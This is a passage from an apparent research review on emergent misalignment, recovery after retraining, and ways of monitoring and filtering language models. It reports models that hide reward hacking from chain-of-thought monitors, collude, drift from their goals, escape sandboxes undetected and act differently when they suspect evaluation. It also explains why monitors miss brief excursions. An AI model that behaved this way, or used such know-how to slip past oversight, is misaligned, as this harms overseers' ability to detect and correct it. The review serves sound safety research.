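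If operators test only after each round of training, a gradual change can look sudden. Frequent behavioural tests use a lot of resources, so Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, monitored models' internal activity instead.

### Training models back

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, looked for a point of no return, which in control theory would be the edge of the capture basin. The experiment first misaligned a small model, Qwen3-4B, by training it on code hacking. In the corrective training, the model reviews its own answers by asking whether its motive, reasoning and result are ethical. Answers that fail become negative examples, and training minimises

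L = L_task + 0.1 L_pref.

L_task is the error on the ordinary task. L_pref falls as the model comes to favour acceptable answers over rejected ones more strongly than a frozen reference copy does.

The model returned to its aligned score from every checkpoint that Kolář tried. Kolář suggests that misaligned settings of the weights are rare and easy to avoid once detected, whereas under the drift hypothesis that Clymer and colleagues examined, they far outnumber aligned ones. Results from one small model cannot settle that disagreement, and the scores were close together. The model answered 24 harmless questions 100 times each, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, judged the answers. In a separate comparison over five runs, models that used the method during the harmful training averaged 91 out of 100, and unprotected models averaged 85. But the judge sometimes gave 85 or 90 to answers that a person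 would not consider misaligned at all, so its errors are about as large as the difference.

Kolář tested the method on a sleeper agent, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained to misbehave only after a trigger. Before the trigger appeared, the model's answers contained nothing for the review to reject, so the method did not correct it. Once the trigger had activated the bad behaviour, the review detected it and training corrected it. This correction would come too late if the first activation caused irreversible harm.

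Repair can take far less data than the damage did. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers weakened the refusals of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models by fine-tuning them on harmless data. Ten examples of safe behaviour were enough to bring the success rate of harmful requests back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Adding a fixed prefix also restored refusals without any training, which suggests that the fine-tuning had suppressed rather than erased what the models had learned about which requests to refuse.

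Some fast recoveries may be artefacts of the training data. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They collected 50 answers to each of eight ordinary questions and used GPT-4o-mini to judge them. Misaligned answers dropped steeply within 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring them back. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model a second time.

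*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that recovery may depend on skills that have little to do with values. Training on each harmful dataset made models worse at recognising their own text, and retraining that skill also reduced misalignment. Retraining a different skill reduced misalignment only where the harmful data had damaged that skill. It did not help models that had become better at the skill after training on bad medical advice.

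Repair may also become less effective if a system keeps entering excursions. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. One set of realignment data lowered the model's unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round but had little effect afterwards, and the score settled at about 0.77. Realignment worked best when it used the same data as the misalignment, with the good and bad answers swapped. Even then, each realignment left the model less safe than the one before, and each misalignment did less damage, until the score stabilised.

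### Why models spring back

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) reversed emergent misalignment in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They measured misalignment by scoring responses to 44 prompts with the safety classifier ShieldGemma-9B. A few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the misalignment, however long the harmful training had lasted.

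Their explanation starts from S, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. Two forces determine how further training changes S. The driving force depends on whether the new data look more like the model's aligned answers or its misaligned ones. The rebound force depends on how the model already distributes its answers. In the simplest case, where the answer is a single word, it is

R = (1 − S) Σ qⱼ² − S Σ pᵢ².

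Here pᵢ is the share of the model's aligned answers that consist of word i, and qⱼ is the share of its misaligned answers that consist of word j. A positive R raises S. The sums of squares are large if the model keeps giving the same few answers.

Suppose that S has fallen to 0.2 and the model divides its aligned answers evenly among ten words. If it divides its misaligned answers evenly among ten words too, R is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.06. If it divides them evenly between only two words, R is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.38. By this account, a model recovers more strongly when its misaligned answers are concentrated on fewer words.

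Huang and colleagues found that aligned models that had learned safety from a fixed template lost it faster than those that had learned it from varied examples. If misaligned models also lose narrowly learned behavior faster, experiments with narrow harmful data overstate how easily a system would recover from wrong goals it had picked up from varied experience.

### Recovery within a conversation

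A model can also misbehave and recover while its weights stay the same. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) asked 48 master's students to get unsafe answers from Minerva-7B, a model trained largely on Italian text, and analysed 597 of the conversations. They counted a recovery when a safe answer followed an unsafe one. Llama Guard 3-1B, a moderation model, flagged unsafe answers in 202 conversations, 87 of which included at least one recovery. On average, the unsafe stretch before a recovery lasted 1.6 turns and the safe stretch after it lasted 3.7. When a larger version of Llama Guard was used instead, 66 of 193 unsafe conversations included a recovery, and the averages were 2.1 unsafe turns and 2.3 safe ones.

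These averages leave out most of the unsafe conversations, because those ended without a recovery. Students generally moved on to another task once an attack worked, so nobody knows how long those conversations would have stayed unsafe. A safe answer may also mean only that the student asked something harmless. The smaller judge agreed with human labels on 77% of conversations and the larger on 70%, so these figures are rough.

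### Learning from rewards and from peers

An agent that keeps a record of what earned it rewards can drift even when no one attacks it. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is named after this drift, in which an agent shifts from the behaviour it learned in training to whatever its recent experience rewards. In one test, agents solved mathematics problems either with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 from their reward, or by unaided reasoning, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one.

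The researchers gave agents five rounds of experience on easy problems and tested them on hard ones after each round. Qwen3-4B used the tool on 45% of hard problems at first and on 25% after five rounds. A version with extra training to use the tool fell further, from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 59% to 47%, almost entirely in the first two rounds. Neglecting a useful tool is a bad habit rather than a harmful goal, but an agent could learn in the same way to break a rule when doing so benefits it.

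Han and colleagues tested such a violation with eight copies of Qwen3-8B, which decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore increases an agent's capital, on average, only if it is more likely than not to succeed. After every round, each agent saw what the others had done and earned.

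When collusion required four participants to succeed, the initial collusion rate was 77% without alignment training, and 57% or 36% with it, depending on the method. These percentages would match 43, 32 and 20 of 56 decisions, which would be a small sample. When success required only two or four colluders, collusion then spread, even among agents with alignment training. When it required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often dropped almost to zero by the third round. Learning from peers therefore prolonged the excursion in some groups and ended it in others, depending on whether the first violations succeeded. Operators may be able to shorten such excursions by ensuring that early violations go unrewarded.

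Alignment training held up better in a bargaining game. Eight agents negotiated a value over six rounds, some told to raise it and the others to lower it. A proposal that failed to move in the assigned direction counted as a violation. Across 87 scenarios, Qwen3-4B's violations rose mainly after the first round, while GPT models' violations rose faster from about the third. Violations stayed low throughout for a version of Qwen3-4B with alignment training.

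### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* measured whether agents could recover from a history of drift that they had not caused. In its trading simulation, drift is

D = 0.5 − 0.5 (B_right − B_wrong)/B_total,

where B_right is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal and B_wrong the money in stocks that conflict with it. If all the money is in the right stocks, D is 0, and if it is all in the wrong ones, D is 1. Uninvested money counts as half wrong.

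Seven recent models kept D near zero through 30 steps of pressure alone. Each was also given ten steps to recover after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted for 30 steps. Over ten runs each, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned D to zero. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. GPT-5-mini's success depended on a prompt that explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held, so unclear instructions may explain some of the apparent drift.

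In a harder version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. Most of the models that took over after the switch recognised the new goal, but only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. The others typically put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental stocks bought under the old goal.

The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency department, where most models recovered over five runs. The models were assigned to put insured patients first while under pressure to put the sickest first. Many people would prefer the behaviour counted as drift here, so the score measures obedience to an instruction, not whether the behaviour is good.

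### Societies that train on their own output

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, let groups of agents based on Qwen3-8B learn from their own output for 20 rounds without human feedback. In one system, one agent wrote questions and another trained by answering them. The researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, and the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy on an 817-question truthfulness test also fell. In another system, which stored conversation summaries in a shared memory, resistance to attack declined more slowly, but truthfulness declined faster.

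The starting score of 3.6 shows that the attack was already effective before any self-training, so the safeguards the agents lost were weak to begin with. The paper argues that safety must decay in every isolated society of this kind, but it tested only one small model and measured resistance to attack and truthfulness, not goals. It also did not test whether the agents could recover.

### Onset and recovery compared

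| Study | Unit | Onset | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Training steps | After step 8 to 36, on insecure code | Not tested |
| Park and colleagues | Training steps | Step 14 to 16, for malice on medical data | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues | Training steps | Varied by design | A few steps |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Training examples | Within 100 | 10, or 50 after 5,000 |
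| Sorokoletova and colleagues | Conversation turns | Not reported | 1.6 to 2.1, if it occurred |
| Han and colleagues, collusion | Rounds | First round | Often by round 3, if collusion was hard |
| *Inherited Goal Drift*, trading | Simulation steps | Present at takeover | Within 10, consistently in two of seven models |
| *The Devil Behind Moltbook* | Rounds of self-training | Worsened over 20 | Not tested |

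Training steps, turns and rounds cannot be converted into one another, and they carry different risks. Sixteen training steps harm no one if the model is not in use, but an agent with e-mail access may need only two turns to leak a patient's file. To estimate the chance of an irreversible act, operators would need to know how many consequential actions their system takes per step, turn or round.

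In experiments where researchers retrained a model, the recovery figures cover only the period after correction began. The researchers already knew the model had gone wrong because they had caused it. In deployment, the problem must first be detected, and that delay may also make the repair harder, though not always by much. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 50 times as much damaging data required only five times as many corrective examples, which is much milder than the runaway growth in the earlier one-variable example.

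The models that recovered easily were also small. Kolář, Rao and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues retrained models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, whereas training on insecure code consistently misaligned only models with more than 200 billion parameters. These recovery results may not apply to the models most prone to misalignment.

### Restored answers and restored goals

A model that passes its old tests again after retraining may not have recovered its old goals. Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful data, retrained them until their scores were all close to the original baseline, and then repeated the harmful training. The longer the first harmful phase had lasted, the faster misalignment returned. A few training steps could be enough to bring it back in full.

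Models with similar test scores went on to behave differently, so the score is not a full state in the control-theory sense. Operators who use it to decide that an excursion is over may leave the system more prone to another excursion than it was before the first. The same effect also helps with repair, since models that had once learned safe behaviour relearned it faster. This may be one reason correction often takes so few examples.

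The other experiments also give reasons for caution about test results. The sleeper agent passed ordinary tests while its bad behaviour was dormant. Matching the length of training answers removed most of an apparent recovery, and retraining a model to recognise its own text improved its alignment score. Tests can also give different results for the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein found both general misalignment and reduced truthfulness in only five of 15 affected cases, so an operator who monitored for only one could have missed the other.

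Perhaps the goals never changed. A model that completes a sentence with a threat may have picked up a way of writing without pursuing any aim. In that case, its return to polite answers is not evidence that a system with settled wrong goals would recover too. Tests of actions over many steps, such as the trades in *Inherited Goal Drift*, come closer to measuring goals, but their results still depend on the situations the testers chose.

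Operators could adapt the relapse experiment as an extra check. After a repair, they would briefly train an isolated copy of the system on the data that had misaligned it, and see whether it became misaligned faster than a copy from before the excursion trained the same way. If it did, that would show that the repair was incomplete, but matching speeds would not prove that the system's goals were right.

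### Why these experiments give no natural rate

Most of these researchers tried to produce misbehaviour by choosing harmful data, rewarding deviation, recruiting attackers or supplying the transcript of an agent that had already drifted. How often excursions arise in ordinary use depends on how often a system meets such conditions and how likely they are to cause an excursion. The experiments provide evidence only about that likelihood, which varies widely. For example, insecure code consistently misaligned two of 12 models, while bad medical advice misaligned all 12.

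Researchers also tend to choose conditions that produce clear effects. Rao and colleagues used financial advice because it had caused the strongest misalignment in earlier work. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original study of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

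*When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closer to ordinary use because its training data were harmless. But the experiment found weaker refusals, which are not the same as wrong goals, and it did not measure how often ordinary users' data would weaken refusals. Measuring how often goals go wrong in normal use would require a record of every update and every failure in systems that learn during that use. Cursor's coding agent, which learned at least twice to avoid penalties, is one such system. Dividing its known failures by the number of updates in the same period would give a first estimate, but it would miss failures that nobody noticed.

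## Experiments: how soon a monitor notices

The operator of a deployed AI system has to tell from its behaviour whether it has gone wrong. With a given monitor, the operator can detect a failure sooner only by accepting more false alarms.

Suppose deletions normally make up 10% of the clinic assistant's actions, and the note about open tickets raises the share to 50%. One deletion means little, because the assistant also deletes things on ordinary days. Several close together are suspicious, but given enough time, that will happen on ordinary days too. In statistics, sequential change detection is the problem of spotting such a change quickly without too many false alarms.

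### Adding up weak evidence

A standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score S that starts at zero. After each action x, the score becomes

S(new) = max(0, S + ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x))),

where p₀(x) is the probability of that action in normal operation and p₁(x) is its probability during an excursion. A deletion is five times as likely during the excursion, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61. Any other action is less likely than usual (50% instead of 90%), so it subtracts 0.59. Because the score can't fall below zero, months of good behaviour do not build up a credit that would delay a later alarm.

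The score is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds that a change has happened by e, or about 2.72. During the excursion, the average action adds

D = Σ p₁(x) ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)),

which here is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or 0.51 nats. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much each observation reveals about the change. If the note raised deletions only to 21%, D would be about 0.05.

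The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. Setting the threshold at ln A ensures that false alarms are at least A actions apart on average. During an excursion the score climbs by about D per action, so

delay ≈ ln A / D.

For one false alarm per million actions, ln A is 13.8. The monitor then takes about 276 actions to notice a change of 0.05 nats per action, and about 28 to notice one of 0.5. If the assistant acts 30 times an hour, the delay is about nine hours for the weaker signal and 55 minutes for the stronger. At the earlier assumed rate of one irreversible act per hundred hours of misdirected work, the chance of at least one such act before the alarm is about 9% for the weaker signal and 1% for the stronger.

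Operators can halve both delays by accepting one false alarm per thousand actions. With a single assistant, they would get a false alarm every day and a half instead of every four years, which the clinic might tolerate. With 100 copies, they would get one every 20 minutes instead of every two weeks, and staff would soon stop reading them. Improving the signal helps more than loosening the threshold, because a tenfold increase in D cuts the delay to a tenth without adding false alarms.

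### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that observations are independent, that operators know both probability distributions, and that the change is sudden and lasts until the alarm. It is also only approximate unless the threshold is high compared with what a single action adds to the score.

Agents violate most of these conditions. Ten deletions in one cleanup job are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so a test that counts them separately will raise more false alarms than its threshold implies. An agent's normal behaviour also changes whenever people give it new work.

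The distribution during an excursion, p₁, is the hardest part to know, because nobody can list in advance everything a wrong goal will make an agent do. Suppose the clinic tunes its test for a rise in deletions to 50%, but the real rise is to 21%. Each action then lowers the score by 0.13 nats on average, so the score keeps falling back to zero and the alarm may take an extremely long time. The opposite mistake causes a much shorter delay. A test tuned for 21% would detect a rise to 50% after about 45 actions, compared with 27 for a test tuned for 50%. Operators should therefore tune for the smallest change that would matter to them.

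### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor may get more information from each observation if it reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as the model processes text. Nghiem and colleagues built such a monitor to detect emergent misalignment and tested it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families.

They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Before any harmful training, they gave each model system prompts that expressed each trait and others that contradicted it. For harmlessness, one prompt described a safe and responsible AI and another an AI without safety constraints. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt gave a direction for each trait.

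Every ten steps of training, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. A statistical model predicted the share of misaligned answers from those seven numbers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, which gave 468 checkpoints. GPT-4o graded the models' answers, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of them were misaligned. The monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.989, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint higher than a randomly chosen safe one 98.9% of the time. A detector that used only the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, reached 0.763.

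Measuring only how far a model has moved, and not in which direction, would be a poor substitute. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained some models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and others on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless answers moved the Llama model 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but almost none of the answers it gave after that training were misaligned.

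### Accuracy and speed

None of these scores depends on the order of the checkpoints, so a monitor can score well and still be late. Suppose a monitor missed the first dangerous checkpoint in each of the 24 runs that became misaligned, and classified every other checkpoint correctly. It would be right on 95% of checkpoints, but all its alarms would come at least ten steps late.

Nghiem and colleagues therefore measured timing separately. Their monitor raised the alarm before the share of misaligned answers passed 6% in four of the 24 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero. The monitor takes little compute and can help decide when to run a full behavioural test, but it gives little advance warning. Even an alarm at the same checkpoint could have come almost ten steps late, because nothing was measured between checkpoints. *Persona Features Control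 Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is more encouraging about lead time. It identified an internal "toxic persona" feature that sometimes revealed misalignment before sampled answers did.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The monitor raised no false alarms in 156 checks across the 12 runs that stayed safe. By the earlier rule of thumb for tests without a failure, this shows only that the rate is below about 2% per check, assuming the checks are independent. These are too few checks to set a threshold of one false alarm per million.

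The monitor's calibration did not carry over well to other conditions. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, activations moved as far in ten steps as they had in about 60 with LoRA, and the monitor missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints. The AUROC stayed above 0.92, so the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, but its alarm threshold was wrong. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it reliable. That is a serious limitation for a system that keeps learning, since an unnoticed excursion would leave it already misaligned as training continued.

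### A drift score for repeated self-improvement

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) monitors a model's output instead of its activations. The researchers put Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering. A goal drift index combines changes in the output's meaning (38% of the weight), statistical distribution (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%). The researchers set these weights using examples that people had labeled as drift or no drift. Work on a task stops if the index passes a threshold, which came out at 0.44.

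Quality rose by 18.3% on programming, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness, and the average index for each kind of task stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. Relying on these figures would be unwise because the paper contradicts itself. It gives the number of calibration tasks as both six and 18, and the share of tasks that settled within the limit as both 27.5% and 91.5%. It also reports 170 cycles in which quality fell, 117 of them in a single task, although no task could run for more than 20 cycles.

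Even if the figures were sound, an index like this would measure changes in text, not in goals. A model that corrects a wrong answer also changes the answer's meaning. On the truthfulness tasks, the average index stayed below the threshold even though separate checks for specific rules recorded 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications.

The experiment also doesn't show how long detection took after drift began. The sixteen tasks that never settled triggered the alarm by passing a threshold after 4.5 cycles on average, but the start of their drift is unknown.

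### Excursions too short to see

An excursion of n actions supplies about nD nats of evidence, and the test will usually miss it if that is less than ln A. At 0.05 nats per action, 100 actions supply 5 nats, short of the 13.8 needed to keep false alarms to one per million actions. Once the assistant returns to normal, its ordinary actions bring the score back towards zero, and the evidence is lost. For a single action to trigger the alarm from a score of zero, it would have to be a million times as likely during an excursion as in normal operation. A few actions may be that distinctive, but most harmful ones, such as deleting a record or e-mailing a file, are also common in normal operation.

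Monitors that average over a period have the same difficulty. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives some idea of the timescale, but only from a simulation without real agents, so the results follow from the model's assumptions. In 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath's alarm goes off when a stability score, calculated over windows of 50 interactions, stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. If the windows don't overlap, that takes 150 interactions, more than the 127 in the median workflow.

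A brief excursion may not lower such a score enough to trigger the alarm. Suppose the score is a simple average, normally 0.94, and the ten interactions during an excursion average 0.4. A window that contains all ten still averages 0.83, so the alarm does not go off. Requiring a problem to persist before raising an alarm reduces false alarms by filtering out brief problems, including real ones.

Scheduled checks can also miss an excursion because it begins and ends between two of them. If checks are an hour apart and an excursion lasts 20 minutes, only one excursion in three coincides with a check, however accurate the check is. In the fine-tuning experiment by Park and colleagues, a check every ten steps would have found no malice at step 10 and a great deal at step 20. If the model had recovered by step 20, the checks would have found no malice at all.

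Operators can partly avoid this by checking after every update instead of on a fixed schedule. The clinic could have examined the note about open tickets at nine in the evening, when the assistant saved it. This works only if the check can recognise a harmful update before it affects any action, which is hard to do when a corrupted memory stays unused for weeks.

### A penalty that reduced disclosure

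Learning can also change the signal a monitor relies on. The detector-erosion model of Clymer and colleagues showed this in theory, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a real case. In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

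Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

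A monitor that counted those terms would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. This was one small run, and it concerned shortcuts in training tasks rather than lasting goals, but it shows that a change in training can make a signal less informative without making it look less reliable.

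### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little control over their written reasoning. The company found this reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning is less able to keep things out of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already out, was an exception. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that it had more of this control than any later model tested by October, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

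By December, the general evidence was less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

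凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to read in such cases. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

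Researchers also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all trials, so about 16% of trials ended in an undetected escape. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, acting on instructions, so the escape rate measures ability rather than inclination.

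Models may also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. In another test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of trials, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Operators who measure normal behaviour in tests may therefore get p₀ wrong, and a monitor calibrated on it could raise too many or too few alarms in use.

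The trend may continue as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can increase the model's control over what it writes. The paper describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

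None of these studies measured detection delay, but the formula shows roughly how much it could grow. If written reasoning supplies 0.5 nats per action and the actions alone supply 0.05, a monitor that can no longer learn from the reasoning needs 276 actions instead of 28. A threshold that gave a tolerable delay with last year's model may give too long a delay with this year's, so operators have to measure the signal again whenever the model changes.

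AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. In the sandbox tests, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Operators can therefore rely on monitors most when harm takes many steps. When a single ordinary-looking action can cause harm, they need a way to block it before it takes effect.

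## Experiments: safe-set filters on language models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so software can intervene between tokens. Several research groups have used this to run safety filters, which change the model's internal state only when it is about to leave a safe set. These filters use the reachability and barrier methods described earlier, but most learn their safe sets from examples instead of computing them from known equations.

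### Text generation as a dynamical system

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat each token as one time step. The full state is everything the model has stored about the text so far, but this grows with every token and soon is impractical to analyse, so they replace it with the activations at the twentieth layer for the latest token. The control is a list of numbers that the filter adds to those activations. Random choice among likely tokens would act as a disturbance, so they have the model always pick the most likely one. The failure set is text that a classifier rates as more likely than not to be offensive.

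The replacement is an incomplete state because the model also draws on what it stored about earlier tokens. Two texts can therefore produce nearly the same activations for their latest token and still continue differently.

### Learning backwards from offensive text

Karnik and Bansal call their method BRT-Align, after the backward reachable tube. They first had each model complete prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts on harmful subjects. After each token, a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimated the probability c that the text so far was offensive. They defined the distance from failure as ℓ = 0.5 − c, which is negative for text the classifier judges offensive.

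The next step works backwards from the end of each response. The value V of the last token is its own ℓ. For every earlier token,

V(t) = 0.01 ℓ(t) + 0.99 min(ℓ(t), V(t + 1)).

Suppose that c is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 over four tokens, so that ℓ is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3. Then V is −0.3 at the fourth token, −0.295 at the third, −0.289 at the second and −0.282 at the first. The text is still harmless at the first token, but V is negative there because of how the text ends. A neural network learns to estimate V from the activations alone, so it can evaluate a new response before the response is finished.

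While the model generates a response, the filter compares V with a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 0.3 depending on the model. The filter does nothing while V stays above the threshold. When V falls to the threshold, the filter can either stop the response or try random changes to the activations within a set radius, keep the change that gives the highest V, and let the model continue from there.

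This V predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, so it does not describe a true backward reachable tube. In the earlier one-variable example, the system fails within two time units from any state above 0.75 even under full correction, and from any state above 0.37 without correction. An alarm based on the uncontrolled forecast comes earlier, which leaves time to act, but operators cannot tell from it whether acting will help.

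### Warning time, false alarms and coherence

Karnik and Bansal tested BRT-Align on five open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Llama2-7b, Ministral-8B, Falcon-7B and gpt-oss-20b. On average, it flagged offensive completions 7 to 10 tokens in advance. That is usually less than a sentence, so software would have time to react but a person would not.

On Llama2-7b, the filter caught 98.5% of offensive completions and passed 75.0% of inoffensive ones. A simpler version, which learns only from the score of the finished response, caught 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Two earlier methods did badly as monitors. SaP, which encloses the safe activations within flat boundaries, flagged almost everything, and RE-Control flagged almost nothing.

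One inoffensive response in four therefore triggers a false alarm. About 14% of Llama2-7b's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive, so at the measured rates, 1,000 responses would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. On another test set, where 4% of responses were offensive, false alarms would outnumber correct ones six to one.

The researchers then steered the responses that had been offensive without a filter. They measured coherence as the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response, with a maximum of 1.

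| Model | Made inoffensive by BRT-Align | Coherence, BRT-Align | Coherence, SaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 0.49 | 0.53 |

SaP kept more coherence partly because it was less effective, making only 12% to 40% of the responses inoffensive. A lower coherence score also doesn't always mean a worse response, since a good answer to an offensive prompt may need to move away from it. But steering did make some responses incoherent. In place of a violent passage, the steered Llama2-7b generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

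Across all prompts, including those that needed no steering, coherence fell by less than 0.03 for every model. The share of safe responses rose from 92.0% to 96.8% for Qwen2-1.5B, but only from 98.1% to 98.3% for gpt-oss-20b, which was rarely offensive even without steering.

BRT-Align limits when it intervenes more than how much it changes the model's activations. For Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon-7B, the permitted change exceeded the largest set of activations the researchers had measured, so the filter could in effect replace the model's state. The researchers used the same tweet classifier to define failure, provide the training scores and evaluate the results, so some of the improvement may come from text that the classifier misclassifies.

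### Barriers learned from attacks

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn control barrier functions instead of a forecast. They collected models' responses to 320 harmful requests that had been disguised or reworded using nine known attack methods. A classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe, and every token received its response's label, so even the harmless opening words of an unsafe response were labelled unsafe. This produced about 2.75 million labelled sets of activations per model.

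Four neural networks then learned four barrier functions. Training pushed all four to be zero or positive on safe activations and at least one to be negative on unsafe ones. The filter, BarrierSteer, merges them into a single function b that is never larger than the smallest of the four, so b is zero or positive only if all four are.

Let v be the change in activations from the previous token to the current one. If b is negative, the filter replaces v with the closest change u that satisfies

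∇b · u ≥ −αb,

where ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest. The solution needs no search:

u = v + ∇b · max(0, −αb − ∇b · v)/|∇b|².

In a one-dimensional example, suppose that b equals the activation and the model would move the activation from 0.2 to −0.5, a change of −0.7. With α = 0.01, the rule requires a change of at least 0.005, so the filter sets the activation to 0.205. With α = 1, the rule requires a change of at least 0.5, so the filter sets it to 0.7. Calculating the correction took 2.4 milliseconds per token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP at its standard setting.

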